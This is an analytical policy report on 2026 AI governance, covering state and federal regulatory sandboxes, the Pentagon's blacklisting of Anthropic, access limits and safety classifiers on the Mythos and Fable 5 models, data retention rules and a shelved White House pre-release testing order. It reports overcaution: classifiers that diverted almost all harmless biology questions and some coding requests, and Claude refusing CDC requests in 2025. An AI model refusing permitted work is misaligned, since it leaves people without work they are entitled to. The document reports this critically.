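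Opponents can reasonably point out that Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before the Doctronic pilot had shown whether software could safely renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The state would reply that acne cream carries less risk than many of the medicines on Doctronic's list. It also sees an urgent need. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group that has agreed to test AI tools with the state, expects up to 40% of today's health care providers to retire by 2035.

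### Texas gives other regulators a veto

Texas created its sandbox through the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it. An applicant describes its system, assesses the likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explains how it would deal with any harm. Once admitted, the applicant can test for up to 36 months and must report every quarter. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the applicant for breaking a waived rule. The sandbox cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

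A company needs approval from the department and from any other agency whose rules are involved. This could make a dispute like Utah's less likely, because the Texas Medical Board regulates doctors instead of advising another agency. Doctronic would probably need the board's consent to renew prescriptions in Texas. The requirement also lets an established profession with enough influence over its regulator block a competitor.

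It is unclear how many companies have used the Texas sandbox. The Inquirer counts Texas among the states waiving rules for AI but doesn't name a product. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, mentioned Texas to Fierce Healthcare only as a state with a programme similar to Utah's.

### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

The British government wants a sandbox that can waive rules across the whole economy. Neither the FCA's sandbox nor the one for medical AI can help a company whose product an Act of Parliament forbids. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for views on an AI Growth Lab that could temporarily suspend or change particular requirements for selected companies. It suggested starting in areas such as health care, professional services, transport and robotics. The government would either run the lab centrally or have a lead regulator run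 each test.

The government proposed to bar the lab from waiving some rules, including those that protect consumers, workers, safety, fundamental rights and intellectual property. These limits address much of the objection to waivers, but they could also leave the lab with little to waive. For example, the rule that only a qualified person may prescribe medicine exists to keep patients safe, so a British company like Doctronic could not get the relief Doctronic got in Utah if ministers applied the limits strictly. Ministers could avoid this by applying the limits loosely, but the limits would then do little to reassure opponents of waivers.

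The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, responded that lawyers needed clarity about how existing rules apply to AI more than they needed fewer rules. Solicitors, like doctors, have reserved work to defend, but the Society also had a practical point. If a firm does not know whether it may put a client's documents into a chatbot, guidance can help without a waiver or a new law.

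The consultation closed on 2 January 2026, and the lab remains a proposal. Its most important power depends on legislation, because Parliament would have to let ministers or regulators suspend laws it had passed. Members who supported a particular test might still hesitate to grant so broad a power.

### A sandbox for federal rules

American states cannot waive federal law, so Doctronic may already have a problem with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the renewal software is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot but has taken a hands-off approach, and the pilot depends partly on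 the agency keeping to that approach.

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750). The bill would let companies that develop or use AI products ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would run the program, to waive or modify federal rules that hinder them. A company would have to explain its product's benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers' money, and how it would reduce those risks.

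Suppose a company like Doctronic asked for relief from an FDA rule on testing medical software. The White House office would pass the application to the FDA, which would have 90 days to decide. If the FDA missed the deadline, it would be treated as having consented. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the FDA. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

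The office would also report to Congress on the waivers and recommend rules to change permanently or repeal. A waiver could therefore lead to the repeal of a rule for all companies. That would address one of Knight and Mitchell's concerns about financial sandboxes, that the benefit goes to the companies that get in first. It would also remove the rule's protection for everyone, including customers of companies that had never taken part in a test.

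The bill went to Cruz's committee and has not become law. No company can yet get a federal waiver under it.

### Supporters and opponents of the SANDBOX Act

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, and other business groups support the bill. They argue that agencies wrote many rules before modern AI existed, and that a company can wait years for an agency to update them while foreign competitors carry on. They say a sandbox would let companies test products under supervision and give Congress evidence about which rules are out of date. Cruz denies that it would be a free pass, because companies would have to manage the risks and obey every rule the government had not waived.

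Public Citizen, the National Consumer Law Center (which represents low-income consumers) and the Center for American Progress (a left-leaning think tank) oppose the bill. Public Citizen objects to waivers as such, saying the bill would treat Americans as test subjects by excusing companies from rules written to protect them. Consumers could still sue under the bill, but a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a patient may not know that software caused the injury. Better deadlines or a different official in charge would not resolve this objection.

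A separate objection to the override concerns who should decide. The White House science office advises the president but does not inspect drug factories or investigate lenders, and it has no staff to match those of the agencies it could overrule. Public Citizen made a similar argument in Utah, writing that general expertise in AI should not supersede the judgment of specialists. Even Hilary Allen's proposal for a powerful federal sandbox let a committee of financial regulators choose the firms. Cruz could meet this objection by giving each agency the final word on its own rules, as Texas does, but supporters would reply that the bill is needed because agencies are cautious.

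The 90-day deadline looks less extreme by itself, since the EU's AI Act and the FCA allow about as long for a sandbox application. But under Cruz's bill, an agency that misses the deadline in effect approves the application. A company could benefit from applying when an agency was short of staff, or from sending an application too complicated to assess in time. Congress could keep the deadline and remove most of this danger by having the head of the agency decide late cases.

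An opponent who objected only to the override and the deadline could therefore accept an amended bill. Public Citizen would probably still oppose one, since it opposed Utah's pilot even though the licensing regulator had agreed to it.

### Why companies like sandboxes more than reviews

Google and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047, while their trade association supports a bill under which companies would also submit test plans to the government. These positions are consistent because the bill's sandbox is voluntary, and a company would enter only if it expected to gain. A compulsory review also applies to companies that expect to lose by it, and the reviewer may find a reason to delay a product they could otherwise have sold.

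The two instruments also differ when an agency is slow to decide. The SANDBOX Act would have let the company go ahead, while a licensing law would usually keep the product off the market. A company that doubts regulators will act quickly has good reason to prefer the Act's approach, even if it has nothing to hide.

This explanation fits a company's commercial interests, but someone may also sincerely believe that old rules block useful products and that new ones would do the same. Developers were divided over SB 1047, and they are divided again over the 2026 bills for binding federal review.

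### The 99 to 1 vote

Cruz's bill would waive only federal rules, although he also wanted to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, so Utah could probably have kept its sandbox while other states lost their safety rules. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money.

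Technology companies and investors complained that they could not follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents included consumer and child-safety groups, state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. The governors' opposition was especially damaging because Republican senators could not dismiss it as hostile to business or to President Trump. State officials were defending both their residents and their own powers, as they had in the 2018 fight over a national financial sandbox.

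Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on matters such as child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole provision. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for removal too, so the result exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from voting against removal.

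Ten weeks later, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act as the first part of a wider plan for AI policy. He kept limits on state laws separate within that plan, so senators could support federal waivers without reopening the fight they had just had. Leaving state law alone avoids the objection that had united governors and attorneys general, but makes the waiver less useful. A company with federal permission to test a prescribing tool would still need a licence or a waiver from every state where it wanted to use it.

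## Customers and the conditions set by AI developers, January to June 2026

Companies like Doctronic asked governments to relax regulations. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to relax its conditions and allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on two limits. In the following months, banks, biologists and software companies objected to other conditions on Anthropic's strongest models, and they usually had more success than the department.

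### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

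These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

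Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the bans on different grounds in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude could not yet be trusted to control lethal weapons. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of people. Its analysts could read only a few of them, but a model could piece together everyone's movements. A better model might remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons but would worsen the surveillance problem.

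### Why the Pentagon refused

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

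Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its request. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two sides agreed about who commands the armed forces but disagreed about whether a company may attach conditions to what it sells them.

Michael has since given a more practical reason. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which made Claude useless to the weapons makers that supply the Pentagon. Those bans would be much broader than the two that remained in February, so Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

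The Pentagon's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, an agency that has had requests refused may reasonably fear that it will happen again at a worse time.

It is unclear how much the limits mattered. OpenAI stated in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company added that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If the Pentagon accepted those terms, it could tolerate limits much like Anthropic's, and the argument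 was mainly about who would interpret them. But a supplier's power under similar wording can vary greatly depending on who decides whether a particular operation breaks the limits.

### The blacklist and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws against tampering by suppliers. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Freedom Bunker notes that the Pentagon meanwhile used Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

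Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied on Anthropic being able to access Claude after the military had installed it, a claim the government had since backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining reason was distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first.

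In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law in that case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though its intentions were good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that it considered necessary and within the contract. The court also accepted that a clean break was more practical than reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

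The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law Lin considered requires an adversary with hostile intent, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusion that Anthropic was not one. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was because of Anthropic's public criticism. The appeals court attributed the action to the failed contract talks, reasoning that the Pentagon had put up with years of the company's advocacy. A contract dispute explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth would forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

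Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. Even a software supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay might count as a risk, according to the National Law Review. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

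The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the employees' support, because their companies could win business from Anthropic's exclusion. The trade associations had a clearer interest, because their members sell software to the government under their own terms.

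On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided two days later. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

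The Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer that changed supplier over a developer's conditions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Contractors are also banned from using Claude to perform defence contracts. It is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, a personnel program built on Claude, so some contractors may go further than the law requires and drop Anthropic altogether.

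### Who got Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic was restricting access to a newer model, Mythos Preview. It announced the model in April 2026 and considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it let about 40 organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. They included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, according to Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

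Some people doubted that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, replied that the companies in Glasswing seemed to believe it was. So did the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary, who called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. The officials' reaction is better evidence than the companies', because a company would want early access to an unusually good security tool even if it thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

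Anthropic itself chose the members of Glasswing. In June it promised a programme to which cybersecurity organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", which suggests that admission had been fairly informal until then. In November the newest Mythos model was still available only to approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies more on tiers of verification than on invitations, so a small security firm can apply even if it isn't important enough for Anthropic to invite. The firm must provide identity documents and accept monitoring. Anthropic also monitors Glasswing members, storing their requests to Mythos 5 for 30 days.

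Independent researchers had no obvious way to join Glasswing. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic invited them to report weaknesses in that model's safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. They could therefore help test the public model, but not Mythos.

Foreign governments still had some access. Britain's AI Security Institute had a short time to test Fable 5's safeguards, and Glasswing had some international partners. In July, OpenAI listed cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, though a partnership need not include access to its strongest models. Governments without such arrangements had to hope one of the companies would find and fix the flaws in the software they used.

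The US government helped decide who could use Mythos. Anthropic planned to add users "in consultation with the US government". After suspending its newest models in June on government orders, it restored access to Mythos 5 first for American organisations that officials had approved.

Officials were also interested in Mythos for the government's own purposes. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. In August Lin noted that the government was still discussing joint work on the model with Anthropic, a company it had labelled a security risk.

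### Fable 5's classifiers

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Mythos 5 for Glasswing members and Fable 5 for everyone. Both cost the same. Fable 5 had additional safety classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic informed the user.

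Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some requests it knew were probably harmless. A classifier that blocks only obviously dangerous requests will miss dangerous ones that look innocent, so the company added what it called a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

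Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes interventions on both dangerous and harmless requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also doesn't show which users are most affected. Suppose 1,000 people each have one session with Fable 5, and 30 of them are biologists asking about their work. If the classifiers divert all 30 biologists and 10 other people, the overall rate is only 4%, but no biologist gets an answer from the model they chose.

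Biologists had a similar experience. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This also affected people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. An update on 7 August cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as reliably as the old one did, roughly 85% of the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

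Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, which extends vetted access beyond cybersecurity.

Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 before restoring the model on 1 July, and warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who asks why a program keeps crashing might be blocked, for example, because the mistake that causes the crash may also be a security flaw. Anthropic did not give a figure for the increase.

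All of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to show that its safeguards rarely inconvenience customers. They suggest that most users noticed little, while people in a few professions lost access to most of the model's new capabilities. They do not show what share of harmless requests the classifiers blocked, in biology or any other field.

### The 30-day rule

Another of Fable 5's conditions mainly affected businesses. Many had bought Claude with "zero data retention", under which Anthropic discards requests and answers after processing them. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic required all requests and answers to be stored for 30 days, even when a customer reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data.

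Anthropic stores conversations to detect attacks that can't be identified from any single request. An attacker might split the work across several accounts, or steal a company's login credentials and send requests that look ordinary individually. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and they can't erase the record of their access. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Flagged material can be kept for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

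Within a day, Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. According to Windows Central, Microsoft worried that an investigation of flagged material could expose confidential information to a rival. Microsoft also offered Fable 5 to its own customers as an option in its Copilot assistant. It warned them that the model's provider, not Microsoft, controlled the stored data, and left them to weigh the risk.

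If Anthropic stored their data, banks, law firms and drug companies would have to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. They could accept that someone had to review suspicious activity, but they wanted their own staff to do it.

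CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and claims that such storage violates European data protection law. That claim is too broad, because the law lets a supplier hold data under a suitable contract, although a large company can take a long time to negotiate one.

Some customers supported the rule. Anthropic published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for being open about how it would handle data. Anthropic selected these statements, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought.

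In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed a system meant to find suspicious patterns across many requests without letting OpenAI see the customer's prompts.

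Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business can keep the 30 days of records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer, whose staff investigate. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the records that triggered it. The company began releasing an early version on 23 November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention, although the classifiers still checked each request as it arrived.

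The new system should work well against a thief with stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It offers less protection if the misuse is by the customer or by an employee who reviews the alerts. The temporary exemption gives up more protection, since Anthropic had called the retained data essential for detecting sophisticated attacks and then stopped requiring it from some customers for months.

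Anthropic credits customers' feedback for the change, while Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* stresses that OpenAI moved first. Competition probably gave the complaints more force, because a bank could now threaten to switch to another developer. But competition can't have started the process, because security specialists from large banks had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic by 1 September, so they must have begun before OpenAI's preview.

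### What customers stood to lose

Customers objected to these conditions for five main reasons. Their own statements support some of them, while others are inferences from their circumstances.

| Motive | Documented | Inferred or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lost function | The Pentagon's complaint about forbidden uses; Anthropic's admission that it blocked harmless biology and coding requests | How much useful work people lost |
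| Privacy | Banks' and software companies' demands to control their own records | Microsoft's fear of exposure to a rival, known only from unnamed sources; security researchers' dislike of identity checks |
| Continuity | The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would alter Claude | Businesses' fear of depending on Fable 5 |
| Price | Anthropic's acknowledgement of feedback on price | Whether price made customers leave |
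| Principle | Hegseth's refusal to give any supplier a veto | Whether this or anger at public criticism led to the blacklist |

Continuity mattered to the Pentagon because it depends on its supplier for each new version of a model. Anthropic could not change a copy of Claude that the military had already installed, but it could train the next version to refuse more requests. Businesses depend on Anthropic in the same way. The suspension of Fable 5 three days after its launch gave them good reason to want a second supplier, but it does not show that they found one.

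Complaints about price are harder to separate from the others. Fable 5 was included in ordinary subscriptions until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it by use. A biologist had little reason to pay extra for a model that sent nearly every biology question to an older one. A biologist's complaint about price may therefore be a complaint about lost function.

There is little public evidence that customers other than the Pentagon left Anthropic over its conditions. Microsoft limited its employees' use of one model. Regulated companies that could not accept the 30-day retention rule could still use earlier Claude models with zero retention, so Anthropic may have kept much of the business that Fable 5 lost.

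The banks' protest fits Olson's theory, which predicts that a few customers with a lot at stake will organise. The banks worked through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Eight of its members helped define who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could look at the records. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in all, but Help Net Security points out that these were large, self-selected buyers. A small law firm with the same duty of confidentiality had to rely on those buyers to ask for what it needed.

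People whose biology questions were blocked had no comparable organisation, yet Anthropic reduced the false positives affecting them more than three weeks before it announced the new system for businesses. Anthropic had a commercial reason to help them, because every diverted question made Fable 5 less worth buying. A government that required the same classifiers by law would lose no sales when they blocked a harmless question, so scattered users would probably have to organise before the government loosened the classifiers.

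## The White House order on early government access, May and June 2026

Anthropic itself chose the conditions on Fable 5 and Mythos, because no American law required a developer to show the government a model before releasing it. Officials needed the developer's consent to test a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had obtained that consent company by company since 2024. In May 2026 the White House tried to formalize this practice.

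### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and presented the change as a retreat from regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the institute's main work stayed much the same. It still tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

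On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so CAISI now had agreements with five companies, but not with Meta.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a copy with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about whether a model can write a working attack if its safeguards make it refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

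CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*. It also had no permanent basis in law and little protection from politics. The Washington Post reported that a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, a former employer. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

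### The May draft

Anthropic's Mythos gave officials a reason to want more than CAISI could offer. Kahn (2026) points out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the intelligence agencies' classified information or advanced cyber skills. The Commerce Department wanted to stay in charge of testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted to take over.

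Officials also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted the government to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

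The draft order was much milder than Hassett or Bannon had in mind. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer could give officials access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The draft stated that this part of the order did not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

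The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would also put off deciding what to do if the testers found a model dangerous.

### Trump calls off the signing

The White House planned a ceremony for the afternoon of 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

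David Sacks had the clearest role in the reversal. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March and remained influential. Officials had briefed him on the draft that week and believed he supported it. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that he began raising objections on Wednesday night and telephoned Trump on Thursday morning without telling his own staff. A senior White House official said that Sacks "derailed" the order.

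Trump may have needed little persuading. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the president "just hates regulation". His vanity may also have mattered. Several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people.

The Washington Post, in an article reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), reported that last-minute calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, helped persuade Trump not to sign. Axios also reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the story false, saying he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign and still did not know what the order contained. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that, according to Meta, Zuckerberg's call also came afterwards.

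One of the Post's sources partly supports them. The source said Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later on Thursday, and then told his staff that the order could not go forward. If so, the two calls may have made Trump firmer in his decision to postpone, but they didn't cause it. Semafor describes another route that would not have required a call to Trump, in which Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. That account fits badly with Musk's statement that he did not know what was in the order.

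Some companies objected only to the terms. Three people told Cai and colleagues, who do not name the companies, that industry officials asked for 14 days instead of 90. One source said they also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software flaws, and whether a company sharing a model with the US government could still show it to allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

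OpenAI broadly supported the draft. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Anthropic had also indicated its support. Both companies already gave CAISI early access and were limiting who could use their strongest cyber models, so the draft would probably have burdened them less than a developer that released everything at once. Stigler's theory predicts support from companies in that position. But the first models to qualify as "covered" would probably have been their own, so the draft would have been an odd way to hinder rivals.

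### Would a voluntary review become compulsory?

Sacks objected mainly that companies would end up needing the government's approval whatever the text said. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, explains that the order Trump eventually signed has no penalty for developers that don't take part and gives officials no power to delay or block a release. Anything that forced developers to take part would therefore have to come from outside the order.

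Hayes and colleagues warn that government purchasing, guidance to particular industries and contract terms could gradually make the review a requirement in practice. Suppose the developer of Harrier, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, skips the review and a rival does not. A federal agency choosing between the two might prefer the reviewed model, if only because that choice is easier to defend. A bank regulator might then advise banks to do the same, and the banks might require the review in their contracts. Within a couple of years, Harrier's developer might have to submit its models to keep its customers, even though Congress had passed no law requiring it.

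A developer might also fear retaliation. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic after contract talks with the company failed, so other companies had a recent example of what could follow a refusal. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the signed order's voluntary process but worried that officials could "weaponize" their discretion against companies they were fighting (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours light regulation, called the order's voluntary nature a fiction (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

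The licensing clause only partly answers this objection. It prevents anyone from reading the order as authority for a licence, but agencies can still prefer reviewed models when they buy software, and the clause does not bind Congress or a president who issues a new order.

A better answer is that the pressure already existed. Kahn notes that the White House, with no formal review system in place, had reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that abandoning the order would leave officials making such demands privately and case by case, with no written procedure for companies to appeal to. This is partly persuasive, but the draft's procedure did little to restrain officials, who could keep the threshold for review secret and continue making informal requests.

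Sacks also told Trump that reviews could hold up small updates to existing models. Officials replied that 90 days was a maximum and that the order would not delay minor updates. However, the text does not exempt updates, so whether they are covered depends on how officials set the threshold. If they fix it at one level of cyber ability, it will cover even small updates to models above that level, and most new models will cross it as the industry improves. If they raise it along with the best available models, it will cover only large advances.

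His third worry was that a later administration would abuse the system, and he pointed to Biden's stricter rules. Officials answered that the order would not bind later administrations. That is true, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's order on his first day, but it also means that a later president could drop the promise about licensing while keeping the tests and the staff. Still, Biden had imposed reporting duties in 2023 without any such system, so the order would probably do little more than save a determined successor some time.

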